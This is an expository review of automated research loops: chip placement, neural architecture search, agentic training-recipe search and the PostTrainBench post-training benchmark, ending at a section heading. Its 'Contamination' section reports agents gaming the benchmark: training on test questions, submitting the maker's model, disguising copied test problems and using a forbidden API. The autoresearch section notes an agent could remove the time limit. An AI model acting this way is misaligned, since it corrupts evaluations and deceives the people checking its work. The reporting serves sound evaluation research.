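Simulated annealing had also become stronger. The new version runs 80 copies in parallel and pauses nine times to compare results. At each pause, the best eight layouts replace all the others, much as FunSearch restarts its weakest islands from the best programs elsewhere. On the same three designs, each in three technologies, this version had the lowest proxy cost of all the methods in six of the nine cases. Its wires were shorter than those of the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, while AlphaChip had the better total negative slack in six,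 by the paper's count.

The results for BlackParrot in 45-nanometre technology show how poorly the proxy cost can predict the final outcome. Lower is better in every column, and the third column gives the size of the total negative slack.

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wires (metres) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 11.2 |
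| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 64.0 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 0.3 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 | 56.8 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | under 12 |

The ranking by lateness is almost the reverse of the ranking by proxy cost. Simulated annealing has the lowest proxy cost, the score that it and AlphaChip both minimize, but the worst timing, while the human layout has the highest proxy cost and the best timing. This is only one design, and the two rankings don't disagree this much on every design. Still, a lower proxy cost alone is weak evidence of a better chip, whether it is used to argue for simulated annealing or for AlphaChip.

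At the cloud prices in the paper, AlphaChip's run on this design would cost about $2,100 and simulated annealing's about $36. Cadence's tool, which took 20 minutes, produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. Goldie and colleagues had called such comparisons unfair because the 2023 study used commercial software years newer than their work. Cheng and colleagues therefore also ran two versions of the tool that predate the *Nature* paper, on Ariane in 7-nanometre technology. These older versions produced wires about 13% shorter than the pre-trained AlphaChip's, but their timing was worse.

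### Training runs that failed

AlphaChip's training sometimes diverged, meaning its error stopped falling and its layouts didn't improve. On MemPool Group in 7-nanometre technology, one of the two versions of AlphaChip still diverged after repeated attempts. Runs with the same design, random seed and machine could also end differently, whereas simulated annealing always gives the same result for a given seed.

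Pre-training helped most on a large design. Cheng and colleagues combined four copies of Google's Ariane design into one with 532 macros, partly because Google had said that it used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500. Training from scratch failed all three times. Training from Google's pre-trained checkpoint succeeded and reached a proxy cost of 0.707 in 189 hours, but simulated annealing reached a better 0.693 in ten hours. Simulated annealing also did better on estimated wire length. The comparison doesn't include timing because Google's public file for Ariane lacks the information needed to measure it.

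On the ordinary Ariane designs, a policy trained from scratch took about as long to find a good layout as the pre-trained ones. This contradicts Google's finding that pre-training saves a great deal of time. Google's documentation had also described the results of training from scratch as comparable to or better than the pre-trained results in the *Nature* paper.

The update supports Google on whether AlphaChip relies on a rough initial placement from commercial software. The 2023 replication had found that it did, and that wires were up to 10% shorter when that placement was good. Goldie and colleagues replied that the original test had forced the system to form badly unbalanced clusters of cells, and that removing the initial placement properly did no harm on a TPU block. With the newer code and longer training, Cheng and colleagues no longer found a benefit from the initial placement.

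### What each side's evidence can establish

Google's record shows that its engineers chose a growing number of AlphaChip layouts for real products. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google wouldn't accept worse TPUs to support a research paper, which is plausible given how much money depends on them. But the record doesn't show how another method would have done on the same blocks. The blind test is better evidence because it compared finished layouts of the same blocks. However, it didn't include simulated annealing, and Google hasn't published the measurements.

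Other researchers can check the San Diego results, and Cheng and colleagues report that some have reproduced the simulated-annealing runs. The results show that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for a low proxy cost on these designs, but they can't show how AlphaChip performs on TPU blocks, which may resemble the 20 blocks in its pre-training much more closely than Ariane or BlackParrot does. Cheng and colleagues left out DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends for positioning the standard cells, because they wanted to test the method in the *Nature* paper.

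AlphaChip may well produce good TPU layouts, and simulated annealing might produce equally good ones if Google tried it with the same computing budget. Google could settle much of this by publishing that comparison, or its own results on public designs. *Communications of the ACM* asked Google for benchmark results in 2024 and didn't receive any. The public evidence favors simulated annealing for minimizing AlphaChip's proxy cost and the commercial tool as the starting point for a finished layout.

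### Agentic Architect

A slow evaluator is less of a problem for a loop that needs few candidates. *Agentic Architect* (Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that improves the design of a processor, not the positions of its parts. Claude Opus 5 writes the changes, OpenEvolve manages the archive, and the detailed simulator ChampSim measures how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle. Each search tries only 100 candidates, so it can test each one on about 60 traces, which are recordings of real programs. With 58 traces, a search runs up to 5,800 simulations of 250 million instructions each. AlphaChip couldn't use such a slow test because it needs hundreds of thousands of layouts.

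Before the simulation, the loop estimates each candidate's chip area and power and rejects designs that exceed the limit on either, usually 30% above the starting design. Without these limits, the loop could raise its score just by adding memory. The simulation then provides data for a second check on power.

Kypriotis and colleagues evolved three kinds of component. A prefetcher loads data into a cache, a small fast memory, before the processor asks for it. On a single core, the prefetcher evolved for the first-level cache made the processor 4.9% faster than the best published design they tested there did. The equivalent gain for the second-level cache was 2.6%. A branch predictor predicts what a program will do next. The evolved one kept 97.6% of a leading design's performance with about a tenth of its area. This saved only 4.6% of the whole processor's power, because the predictor is a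 small part of the processor.

The third component decides what to remove from a cache when it is full. The simplest rule, called LRU, removes the data the processor has gone longest without using. One search started from LRU and another from Mockingjay, a strong published design. The table shows speed on one core relative to LRU, for the traces used in the search and for 155 held-out traces.

| Design | Search traces | Held-out traces |
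|---|---|---|
| Mockingjay | 1.059 | 1.017 |
| Evolved from Mockingjay | 1.060 | 1.024 |
| Evolved from LRU | 1.049 | 1.040 |

The design evolved from LRU scored worst during the search but best on new programs, so anyone choosing by search score would have picked the wrong design. Mockingjay's own gain also fell on the held-out traces, even though the loop hadn't tuned it, so part of the drop comes from harder programs rather than overfitting. The held-out traces include a collection from Google that the search never used, and Mockingjay did badly on it.

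The search that started from LRU also needed human help. Early attempts kept arriving at Mockingjay's way of ranking data, so Kypriotis and colleagues banned it in the prompt. They also removed a trace that gave misleading results in the search's short simulations.

The final tests ran about five times as many instructions per trace, but in the same simulator, ChampSim. They show that the designs work on new programs and in longer runs, but they can't reveal errors in the simulator. The area and power figures come from models of 65-nanometre technology, which is several generations older than the technology in Google's TPUs. Kypriotis and colleagues don't report building any of the designs in hardware.

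## Searching for model architectures

Neural architecture search is an automated research loop whose candidates are designs for neural networks. A design specifies the network's operations, such as convolution or attention, and how they connect. As with AlphaChip, early systems got good results with enormous amounts of computing, and other researchers then found that a much simpler method came close.

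### From 22,400 GPU-days to four

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used a small neural network to propose architectures. The network specified each image classifier one choice at a time. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's accuracy as the reward. The search trained 12,800 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days.

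Later systems designed only a small block, called a cell, and stacked copies of it to make a full network. Even so, NASNet (2018) needed about 2,000 GPU-days and AmoebaNet (2019) about 3,150, mostly to train networks that the search then discarded.

Weight sharing avoids most of that work. The system trains one large network that contains every candidate, and each candidate uses the weights from its part of that network. Scoring a candidate then takes seconds instead of hours. ENAS, another system from 2018, used weight sharing to cut a search to about half a GPU-day.

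DARTS (2019), by Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang, also does away with trying one choice at a time. For each connection in the cell, it computes a weighted mix of all the operations on a menu:

mix(x) = w₁·o₁(x) + w₂·o₂(x) + …, where wᵢ = exp(αᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

Each o is an operation, such as a 3×3 convolution, and each α is an adjustable number. The loss changes smoothly with α, so the computer can calculate which way to move α, as it does for ordinary weights. If three operations have α values of 1, 0 and 0, their shares of the mix are 58%, 21% and 21%. DARTS relies on people to fix the list of candidate operations in advance, and at the end it keeps the ones with the largest shares.

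### Why random search came so close

Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested DARTS against a simpler method in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They kept weight sharing and DARTS's search space but picked the architectures at random. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 after full training of the final design.

| Method | GPU-days of search | Test error |
|---|---|---|
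| AmoebaNet | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| NASNet | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.7 | 2.85% |

The gap between DARTS and random search is about as large as the variation between repeat runs.

A year later, Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci compared eight search methods on five datasets in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2020). Many of the methods barely beat the average random architecture from their own search space. When the researchers trained more than 200 random architectures from the DARTS space, nearly all scored within about one percentage point of each other. The training recipe had a larger effect on accuracy than the choice of architecture.

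People had already made most of the design choices before the search began. They had chosen a short menu of operations known to work well, a skeleton of stacked cells copied from successful hand-made networks, and a carefully tuned training recipe. In such a space, even a poor search finds a decent network, and a good search can improve on it only a little. Weight sharing also made it harder to pick the best candidate, because candidates often rank differently when scored with shared weights than when each is trained on its own.

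### When a language model writes the architecture

A language model can write an architecture as ordinary code, so nobody has to define a set of options for it to choose from. But most possible programs aren't working networks. For example, if one layer outputs 96 features instead of 64, the next layer has to accept 96, and any shortcut connection that adds two outputs needs both to have the same number of features.

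Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models*, asked a small language model with 7 billion weights to change only the widths of a network's layers. Even with this narrow task, 200 of its 220 designs failed basic checks. The best of the 20 valid designs reached 31.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories, compared with 25.0% for the best starting design. Each network trained for only one pass through the data, so the highest-scoring widths learn quickly but may not be the best after longer training.

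*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues that language models tend to reuse a narrow set of patterns from their training data, so even their valid designs may be familiar ones. Its system extracts reusable modules from existing code and rearranges them with rules that keep the network valid. A separate algorithm steers the search towards varied designs, and the language model only fills in the remaining choices.

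### ASI-Arch

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, the best-known architecture search of this kind. It looked for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size instead, usually a matrix S. In DeltaNet, the design that ASI-Arch started from, each token produces a key k and a value v, and updates the memory by

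Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

The product Sₜ₋₁kₜ is the value the memory currently holds for that key. The update moves this value a fraction β of the way to the new one.

ASI-Arch used an evaluation cascade with three sizes of model:

| Parameters | Designs trained | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1,773 | 1 billion tokens |
| 340 million | about 150 | 1 billion tokens |
| 1.3 billion | 5 | 15 billion tokens |

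The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of them on the smallest models. One language model proposed designs and wrote the code, drawing on summaries of about 100 papers, and other models fixed errors and analysed the results. A candidate's score averaged its improvement in training loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and a grade from a language model for qualities such as novelty and elegance.

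Xu and colleagues report that 105 designs beat the best existing ones at 340 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best design averaged 52.01% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human-made design. Xu and colleagues emphasize that their design's gain over DeltaNet is almost three times Mamba2's. But it beat DeltaNet by 1.5 points on the eight benchmarks used in the search and by only 0.25 on the six others. Averaged over the five finalists, the gains were 0.77 and 0.29 points, respectively. The finalists were also 18% to 32% slower to train than DeltaNet, so DeltaNet could have trained on more text in the same computing time.

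The first version of the paper, from July 2025, drew a lot of criticism. It called ASI-Arch a demonstration of "artificial superintelligence" for AI research and claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery because the number of record-beating designs grew linearly with computing power. Critics said that one linear trend doesn't establish a law, that a language model's grades may reward persuasive descriptions, and that the top designs' scores might be due to random variation. The revised version has a plainer title and no longer mentions superintelligence.

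The objection to the straight line seems right, because if every candidate has the same chance p of beating a fixed baseline, N candidates produce about pN successes even if the loop learns nothing. Here, 105 of 1,773 attempts succeeded, or about 6%. A better measure of progress is how much the best design improves.

The revision adds a comparison with OpenEvolve, in which each system used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and made 120 attempts. ASI-Arch lowered the training loss by 6.4% from DeltaNet's level, and OpenEvolve lowered it by 0.9%. Part of the reason is that ASI-Arch had about 45 usable designs to choose from (37.4% of its attempts), while OpenEvolve had about 10 (8.3%). Checking and repairing the code seems to matter a great deal, at least with this model.

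### Sixteen specialists

Stronger models have made invalid code less of a problem. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) reports a search in which 63 of 80 rounds ended with a trained and tested design. Each of sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra had a guide of about 2,000 words to a different field, such as streaming algorithms or Bayesian filtering. A rule like the one in ERA's tree search chose which copy worked next. Two reviewers could reject a proposal before it used any GPUs, and a separate agent wrote the code.

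The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a 2026 descendant of DeltaNet. All the models had about 150 million parameters and the same training budget of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so designs that needed more operations per token trained on less text. On an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, each candidate would take about 11 hours to train, and all 63 would take about 700 hours.

The best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a vector to the memory matrix. The vector contributes the same information to every query, while what the matrix contributes depends on the query. When the combined prediction is wrong, the vector updates first and the matrix then corrects the remaining error. An earlier version updated them in the opposite order, which improved language modelling but worsened retrieval and common-sense reasoning. Another agent saw that result and reversed the order. A greedy loop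 that rejected the earlier version and kept no record of it could easily have missed CFDN.

Liu and colleagues then trained CFDN with 1.3 billion parameters on 87 billion tokens. It did better than GDN2 and two older designs in every category, although some of the margins were small:

| | GDN2 | CFDN |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 52.65% | 54.53% |
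| Finding facts hidden in long texts | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Retrieval from real documents | 32.52% | 33.41% |

The search's retrieval score was badly misleading. To save time, the search tested retrieval by giving the model the first token of the answer and checking whether it could predict each of the others. On one task with texts of 4,096 tokens, the small CFDN passed 98% of these tests and GDN2 passed 25%. When the models had to write the whole answer, CFDN got 1% right and GDN2 got 19%. CFDN still had the higher average over all the retrieval tasks, at 29.8% compared with 25.8%, but its lead was much smaller than in the search's test, where the averages were 50.0% and 28.9%.

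Without the guides to different fields, the search stopped improving after round 22, whereas the full team found CFDN in round 68. The full team's best overall score was 1.04, compared with 0.54 without the guides, 0.56 when the agents lost their private notes between rounds, and 0.76 when they simply took turns. Varied backgrounds could plausibly help a search escape a dead end, but each version ran only once, so these differences could be partly luck.

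A language model can also arrange existing blocks instead of inventing new ones. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 24 hours to test arrangements with a few million parameters, then enlarged the best to as many as 3 billion. At 1 billion parameters, the best pure Transformer improved accuracy by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, and the best mixture of Transformer and Mamba layers improved it by 3.8%. In *Composer*, Acun et al. (2026) had reported average gains of up to about 2% from searching at small scale and enlarging the best designs, so the agents may account for only part of the improvement.

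### Do agents search architectures or adjust settings?

Li's study of 10,469 dashcam experiments found that architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores. The figure comes from an analysis of variance, which groups the experiments by architecture and calculates

η² = variation between the groups' averages ÷ total variation

A value of 1 means the architecture completely determines the score, and 0 means all architectures do equally well on average. The remainder is due to training settings and noise.

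η², the share of the variance in scores that architecture explains, depends heavily on which architectures are compared, and including one weak architecture can be enough to make the choice look important. Suppose two architectures average 0.90 and 0.55, and the settings move each score by about 0.02, which gives an η² of 0.99. If the weaker one is replaced with an architecture that averages 0.89, η² falls to 0.06, although the settings affect the scores as much as before.

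Something like this happened in Li's data. The 94% comes from 838 experiments spread unevenly over 12 combinations of feature extractor and encoder. With ten experiments from each of 11 combinations, the figure drops to 50%. Among experiments that used the best extractor, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. The choice of pretrained extractor therefore mattered most, and the extractor's weights stayed fixed throughout. V-JEPA 2 was trained on video, so it's not surprising that it beat extractors trained on still images at recognizing collisions. The agents did more than adjust numerical settings, but mainly by choosing a good pretrained extractor from the available options.

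Li also measured how quickly the search improved. After N experiments, the best score roughly followed

best score = a − b · N⁻ᶜ

where a is the score that the search would eventually approach. With c = 0.11, doubling the number of experiments closes only 7% of the remaining gap, and halving the gap takes about 550 times as many. Random search had a larger exponent, 0.77, but it was heading for a lower limit, 0.976 compared with 0.994. The good fit is weak evidence for the formula, because a running best can only go up, and shuffled versions of the same data fit it fairly well too. The scores in this comparison also start at 0.985, although Li gives 0.9245 as the best result of the study, so the exact exponent deserves some caution.

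Bugs held the search back more visibly than the slow power law did. For weeks, the code used the same loss function and pooling method regardless of what the agents chose, and 8,730 experiments ran on the wrong split of the data. People, not the agents, found these faults. As people fixed four bugs over three days, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925.

### Changing how a trained network runs

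A loop can avoid the cost of training by changing how an existing network uses its layers. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026), from November, describes a search for ways to run some layers several times in a row. If B is a group of layers and h is the data passing through it, the simplest version computes

hₖ₊₁ = B(hₖ)

for a few repetitions. The language model writes code that decides which layers repeat, how to combine their outputs and when to reuse earlier results. It can also write its own diagnostic code to look inside the network. The weights never change, and the finished program runs without the language model.

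Each image search tried 80 programs over nine rounds. On RAE, a model that turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps, the fastest program raised a score for following the prompt from 38.6 to 44.4 with about a fifth of the computing. It saved computing by cutting the number of steps from 50 to 6, although each step needed about 60% more computing. A fairer comparison, on another model called Looped-DiT, gave both versions 25 steps and equal computing, and the score rose from 83.2 to 85.1. For text, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 4,145 questions rose from 63.8% to 65.5%, or about 69 more correct answers.

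An architecture search that reuses trained weights gets results quickly, but it can only find designs that work with those weights. It can't find a new kind of attention, such as CFDN, that has to be trained from scratch.

### Why architecture searches stall

The near-ties between designs that made random search look so good in the DARTS space are still a problem. ASI-Arch's 105 chosen designs scored between 42.4% and 44.6% at 340 million parameters. The design with the best benchmark score at 20 million parameters was about average at the larger size. Each score at the smaller size was an average over seven benchmarks of 500 questions, so the choice of questions alone adds an error of about 0.8 points.

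A single benchmark can account for much of the gap between two architectures' average scores. At 1.3 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues measured a lower average for Gated DeltaNet than for DeltaNet, the model it was meant to improve on. The difference was 0.58 points, of which 0.47 came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ also accounted for 0.8 points of CFDN's 1.9-point lead over GDN2 in common-sense reasoning. Allen-Zhu, the Meta researcher who introduced canon layers, warns that noise often dominates comparisons at this size, even after training on 100 billion tokens. Repeating the runs with new seeds would help, but each repeat requires another full training run.

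A new design also needs its own training settings before anyone can judge it. Xu and colleagues trained every candidate with the baseline's optimizer settings, as did Liu and colleagues, and ASI-Arch's instructions prohibited the proposer from changing the configuration. Using the same settings is fair in one sense, but it favours designs similar enough to the baseline to work with them. Trying five learning rates for each of Liu and colleagues' 63 candidates would have taken 315 training runs.

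*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* shows how much the best settings can change. An agent developed an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, then enlarged it to 22 million for CIFAR-100. The effects of three settings reversed:

| Setting | Effect on CIFAR-10 | Effect on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Blending pairs of training images | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
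| Softening the correct labels | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Turning off random layer-skipping | +0.46 | −0.60 |

The dataset changed along with the network, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the agent reused its old settings and didn't check them until a person told it to, and those settings alone could have made a good architecture fail.

Speed limits create a similar bias. Attention and DeltaNet have kernels that engineers have optimized for years. A new operation usually starts as a series of standard ones, each of which reads its input from memory and writes its output back, so it may run slowly even if a dedicated kernel would make it fast. ASI-Arch stopped any run that was more than twice as slow as its baseline, and Liu and colleagues rejected designs that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step. It is reasonable to reject slow models, but the measured speed depends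 on the available kernel as well as the design. Neither paper measures how many good designs these limits excluded. A loop that writes kernels could write one for each promising candidate before the speed test, but this would require a second search.

The starting program also limits what a loop tries. ASI-Arch's instructions called for bold changes but required every candidate to keep DeltaNet's inputs and outputs, main dimensions and name in the code. The finalists all added parallel paths to DeltaNet, with gates that control how much each path contributes. A language model traced the source of each component in the 105 best designs and attributed only 6.6% of them to original ideas. Liu and colleagues likewise fixed the number of layers, their width and everything outside the memory mechanism.

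In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research*, the selection rule made the agent more likely to get stuck. The first accepted change added a standard layer missing from the starting network and provided 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. Of 29 consecutive later changes, only 6 helped, and by tiny amounts. The researchers then gave the agent access to the literature and more freedom to change the code. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the agent got stuck again. It wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another variation on its best design. The workflow required it to build on that design, and 18 attempts improved accuracy by only 0.26 points.

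*EvoTreeNAD* (2026) describes a search that starts from an empty program, with no seed architecture and no preset list of options. This removes the influence of starting code, but the language model still draws on its training data, so it may well begin by writing a familiar network.

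## Searching for training recipes

A training recipe includes the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, data, loss and everything else about training except the architecture. Many of these are single numbers or short pieces of code, so a proposer can change them without causing the mismatched layers that break many new architectures. Recipe searches cover both pre-training and post-training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and validation loss is its usual score. Post-training turns that model into an assistant that follows instructions and solves problems, and researchers usually score it on benchmarks.

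### Karpathy's autoresearch

Autoresearch, released in March 2026, consists mainly of three files. The agent may not edit `prepare.py`, which downloads the training text, builds the vocabulary, sets the five-minute limit and contains the function that computes bits per byte. `train.py` contains the network, the optimizer and the training loop, all of which the agent may change. `program.md` gives the agent its instructions in plain language, including what it must leave alone. The user is supposed to keep improving this file while the agent improves the training script.

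The five-minute limit excludes start-up and compilation. Because it applies to time rather than training steps, the loop finds the best recipe for one machine, and a different one might work better on a slower processor.

The time limit and the scoring function are in the locked file, but the agent can edit the script that stops the training and calls the scoring function. An agent could delete the stopping code and train for longer, so autoresearch depends on the agent following its instructions.

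One logged run lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9773 bits per byte in 89 experiments. Another started from the same 0.9979 but applied the earlier findings at the outset, such as half the batch size and nine layers. VentureBeat reports that it reached 0.9697 after 126 experiments. The first run had improved the score by 0.0206, and the second improved on that result by only 0.0076. The new gains came mainly from applying weight decay to more of the network and rescaling the initial weights. Karpathy noted that gradually raising the learning rate at the start, which had helped before, did not help again. Neither did a particular random seed, whose earlier benefit had been luck.

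Karpathy then let the agent work for two days on a 12-layer model. It tried about 700 changes, of which roughly 20 helped. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a set of course notes, the helpful changes also worked on a 24-layer model. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of 11%, or about 0.6% per change.

Karpathy described six of the changes when announcing the result:

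| Change | Type |
|---|---|
| Adding a missing multiplier that sharpens attention | repaired oversight |
| Regularizing one set of embeddings that had no regularization | repaired oversight |
| Widening the range of the short-range attention layers | setting |
| Correcting the averaging constants in the AdamW optimizer | setting |
| Adjusting the weight-decay schedule | setting |
| Adjusting the initial weights | setting |

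None of the six changes is a new method. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a post on the blog gu-log, also calls them standard engineering and credits the agent's patience. But Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand for a long time, so the agent found improvements that an expert had missed.

### The AutoML objection

According to Fortune, some critics said that Karpathy had only rediscovered part of AutoML (automated machine learning), an older family of methods that includes hyperparameter tuning and neural architecture search. Companies such as Google and Microsoft have used AutoML for years. Karpathy replied that the older architecture searches were far too weak to compare, whereas a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from its earlier experiments and search the internet.

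The critics are right about most of the gains. Four of the six changes in the table adjust settings, and on the same script the statistical method TPE, restricted to fourteen settings, did as well as a frontier model editing the code. Karpathy's reply is stronger for the other two changes, which fix oversights. TPE can only tune the settings it is given, and someone would have to suspect that a multiplier was missing before listing it. An agent that reads the code can notice the omission itself. Even the fourteen settings were chosen by people who had read the script and judged which numbers mattered.

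### Optimizers and losses

A recipe search can also look for new rules instead of better settings for existing ones. The optimizer, for example, is the rule that turns gradients, which show how the loss responds to each weight, into weight updates. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which evens out the step sizes.

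*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), mainly by researchers at Google, describes an evolutionary search for a better rule. It used no language model. Each candidate was a short program made of basic mathematical operations, and random edits inserted, deleted or altered its lines. The search started from AdamW, scored candidates by training small models with them, and used larger models to eliminate rules that worked only at small scale. It took about 3,000 TPU-days. The researchers then simplified the winning program, which they called Lion:

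c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)
m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here w is a weight, g its gradient, m a running average of past gradients, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay. By default, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99. Because Lion uses only the sign of c, every weight moves the same distance, apart from the weight decay. With η = 0.0001, a weight with c = 0.3 goes down by 0.0001, and a weight with c = −0.002 goes up by 0.0001. Lion stores one running average instead of two. At four bytes per number, this saves 4 GB of memory for a model with a billion weights.

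The researchers reported that Lion improved image classification accuracy by up to 2% and matched or beat Adam on language modelling. Later comparisons on language models were less favourable. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) gave each method the same computing budget and found that Lion's advantage disappeared when the baseline's learning rate decayed fully by the end of training. In *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024), Zhao, Morwani and colleagues tuned several optimizers separately and found that Lion and Adam performed about equally well. Lion still saves memory, but much of its apparent speed advantage seems to have come from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines.

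In October 2025, Google DeepMind's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* extended this work to reinforcement learning, where the loss depends on targets that people normally define by hand, such as an estimate of future reward. The system trained a neural network to produce those targets, using the experience of many agents in many environments. The resulting rule beat existing ones on a standard set of Atari games and did well on benchmarks that weren't used in the search. Like DARTS, the system adjusted its rule with gradients instead of testing separate candidates. The drawback is that the rule is itself a neural network, so people can't read it and see what it does, as they can with Lion's three lines.

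### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out post-training from start to finish. Each agent gets a base model (one that has been pre-trained but not post-trained), a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100. It gets no training data or starter code, and must submit a trained model at the end.

The study used four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights and seven tasks: two kinds of mathematics, science questions, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling, in which a model has to write a correct call to a piece of software. This gives 28 combinations. The overall score is a weighted average, where the weight of each task is proportional to

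1 ÷ (score of the makers' tuned models − score of the base models).

The makers' tuned models are the official versions that the companies had post-trained themselves. These weights make it easy to interpret the overall score, because the fraction

(agent − base) ÷ (makers' tuned − base)

equals the average share of the gap that the agent closed on the seven tasks.

The base models scored 7.5%, and the makers' tuned models scored 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9%. About half a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 23.2%, closing 36% of the gap between the base models and the makers' tuned models.

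Function calling accounts for about a third of that improvement. Opus 4.6 raised the function-calling score from 1.5% to 75.9%, but reached only 5.0% on competition mathematics. Epoch AI describes the overall score as a measure of broad post-training competence, which seems generous for results this uneven. The base models scored 18.1% without training when their prompts included a few worked examples, so much of the early progress may have come from teaching models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected that to be enough to reach about 30%.

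The agents beat the companies' own versions of the models on a few narrow targets. One agent post-trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. The agent only had to optimize for one test, whereas Google needed a model that was good at many things.

Nearly all the agents used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Agents typically wrote several versions of the training script, in one case up to ten, changing the data and settings but not the method. Many stopped well before their ten-hour limit.

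### Contamination

The rules prohibited training on the test questions and submitting a different model. A language model audited the runs, and any run it found breaking them received the base model's score. In the later evaluations, the auditor flagged contamination 23 times across five agents.

Some cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 science questions ten times in its training data, with a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 submitted the maker's tuned version of a model after its own attempts had produced garbage. Other cases were harder to spot. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems and their solutions from the test and added `_custom` to the function names. It also looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples for those failures.

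An agent may also lose track of a rule. After about two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's interface. Around the seventh hour, after several failed training runs, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the model's context by then.

They also suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, since Opus 4.6 had both the best score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score, 21.6%, and no flags. With so few agents, the pattern could easily reflect differences between companies' models rather than capability.

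### The newest scores

By November 2026, agents had closed most of the gap:

| Source | Tasks and models | Base | Best agent | Makers' tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues, March | 7 tasks, 4 models | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |
| *TrainExplorer*, November | 7 tasks, 4 models | 7.5 | 39.0 | 51.1 | 72% |
| Zheng and colleagues, November | 6 tasks, 1 model | 15.5 | 53.7 | 61.2 | 83% |

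The first two rows are directly comparable. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a group of agents built on the open model GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 when run alone in Claude Code. The best general-purpose agent in that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 36.2.

The last row uses a newer version of the benchmark that leaves out function calling, and it covers only Qwen3-4B. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 53.7 and GPT-6 Astra second with 50.8. The model Fable 5.1 trained beat the maker's own model on writing, health advice and programming. It trailed overall almost entirely because of competition mathematics, where it scored 25% and the maker's model scored 53%.

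Zheng and colleagues trained the proposer. They collected 350 complete records of agents post-training models and fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on them, which raised its score from 36.6 to 45.6. A run with a good final result can include bad decisions, so in a second version they had a language model judge each decision and excluded the poor ones from the training signal, but kept them visible as context. This version scored 48.2 with about three quarters of the training tokens. The records overlap with the programming test, but that test contributed only about half a point of the 11.7-point gain.

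### Four agents working for 104 hours

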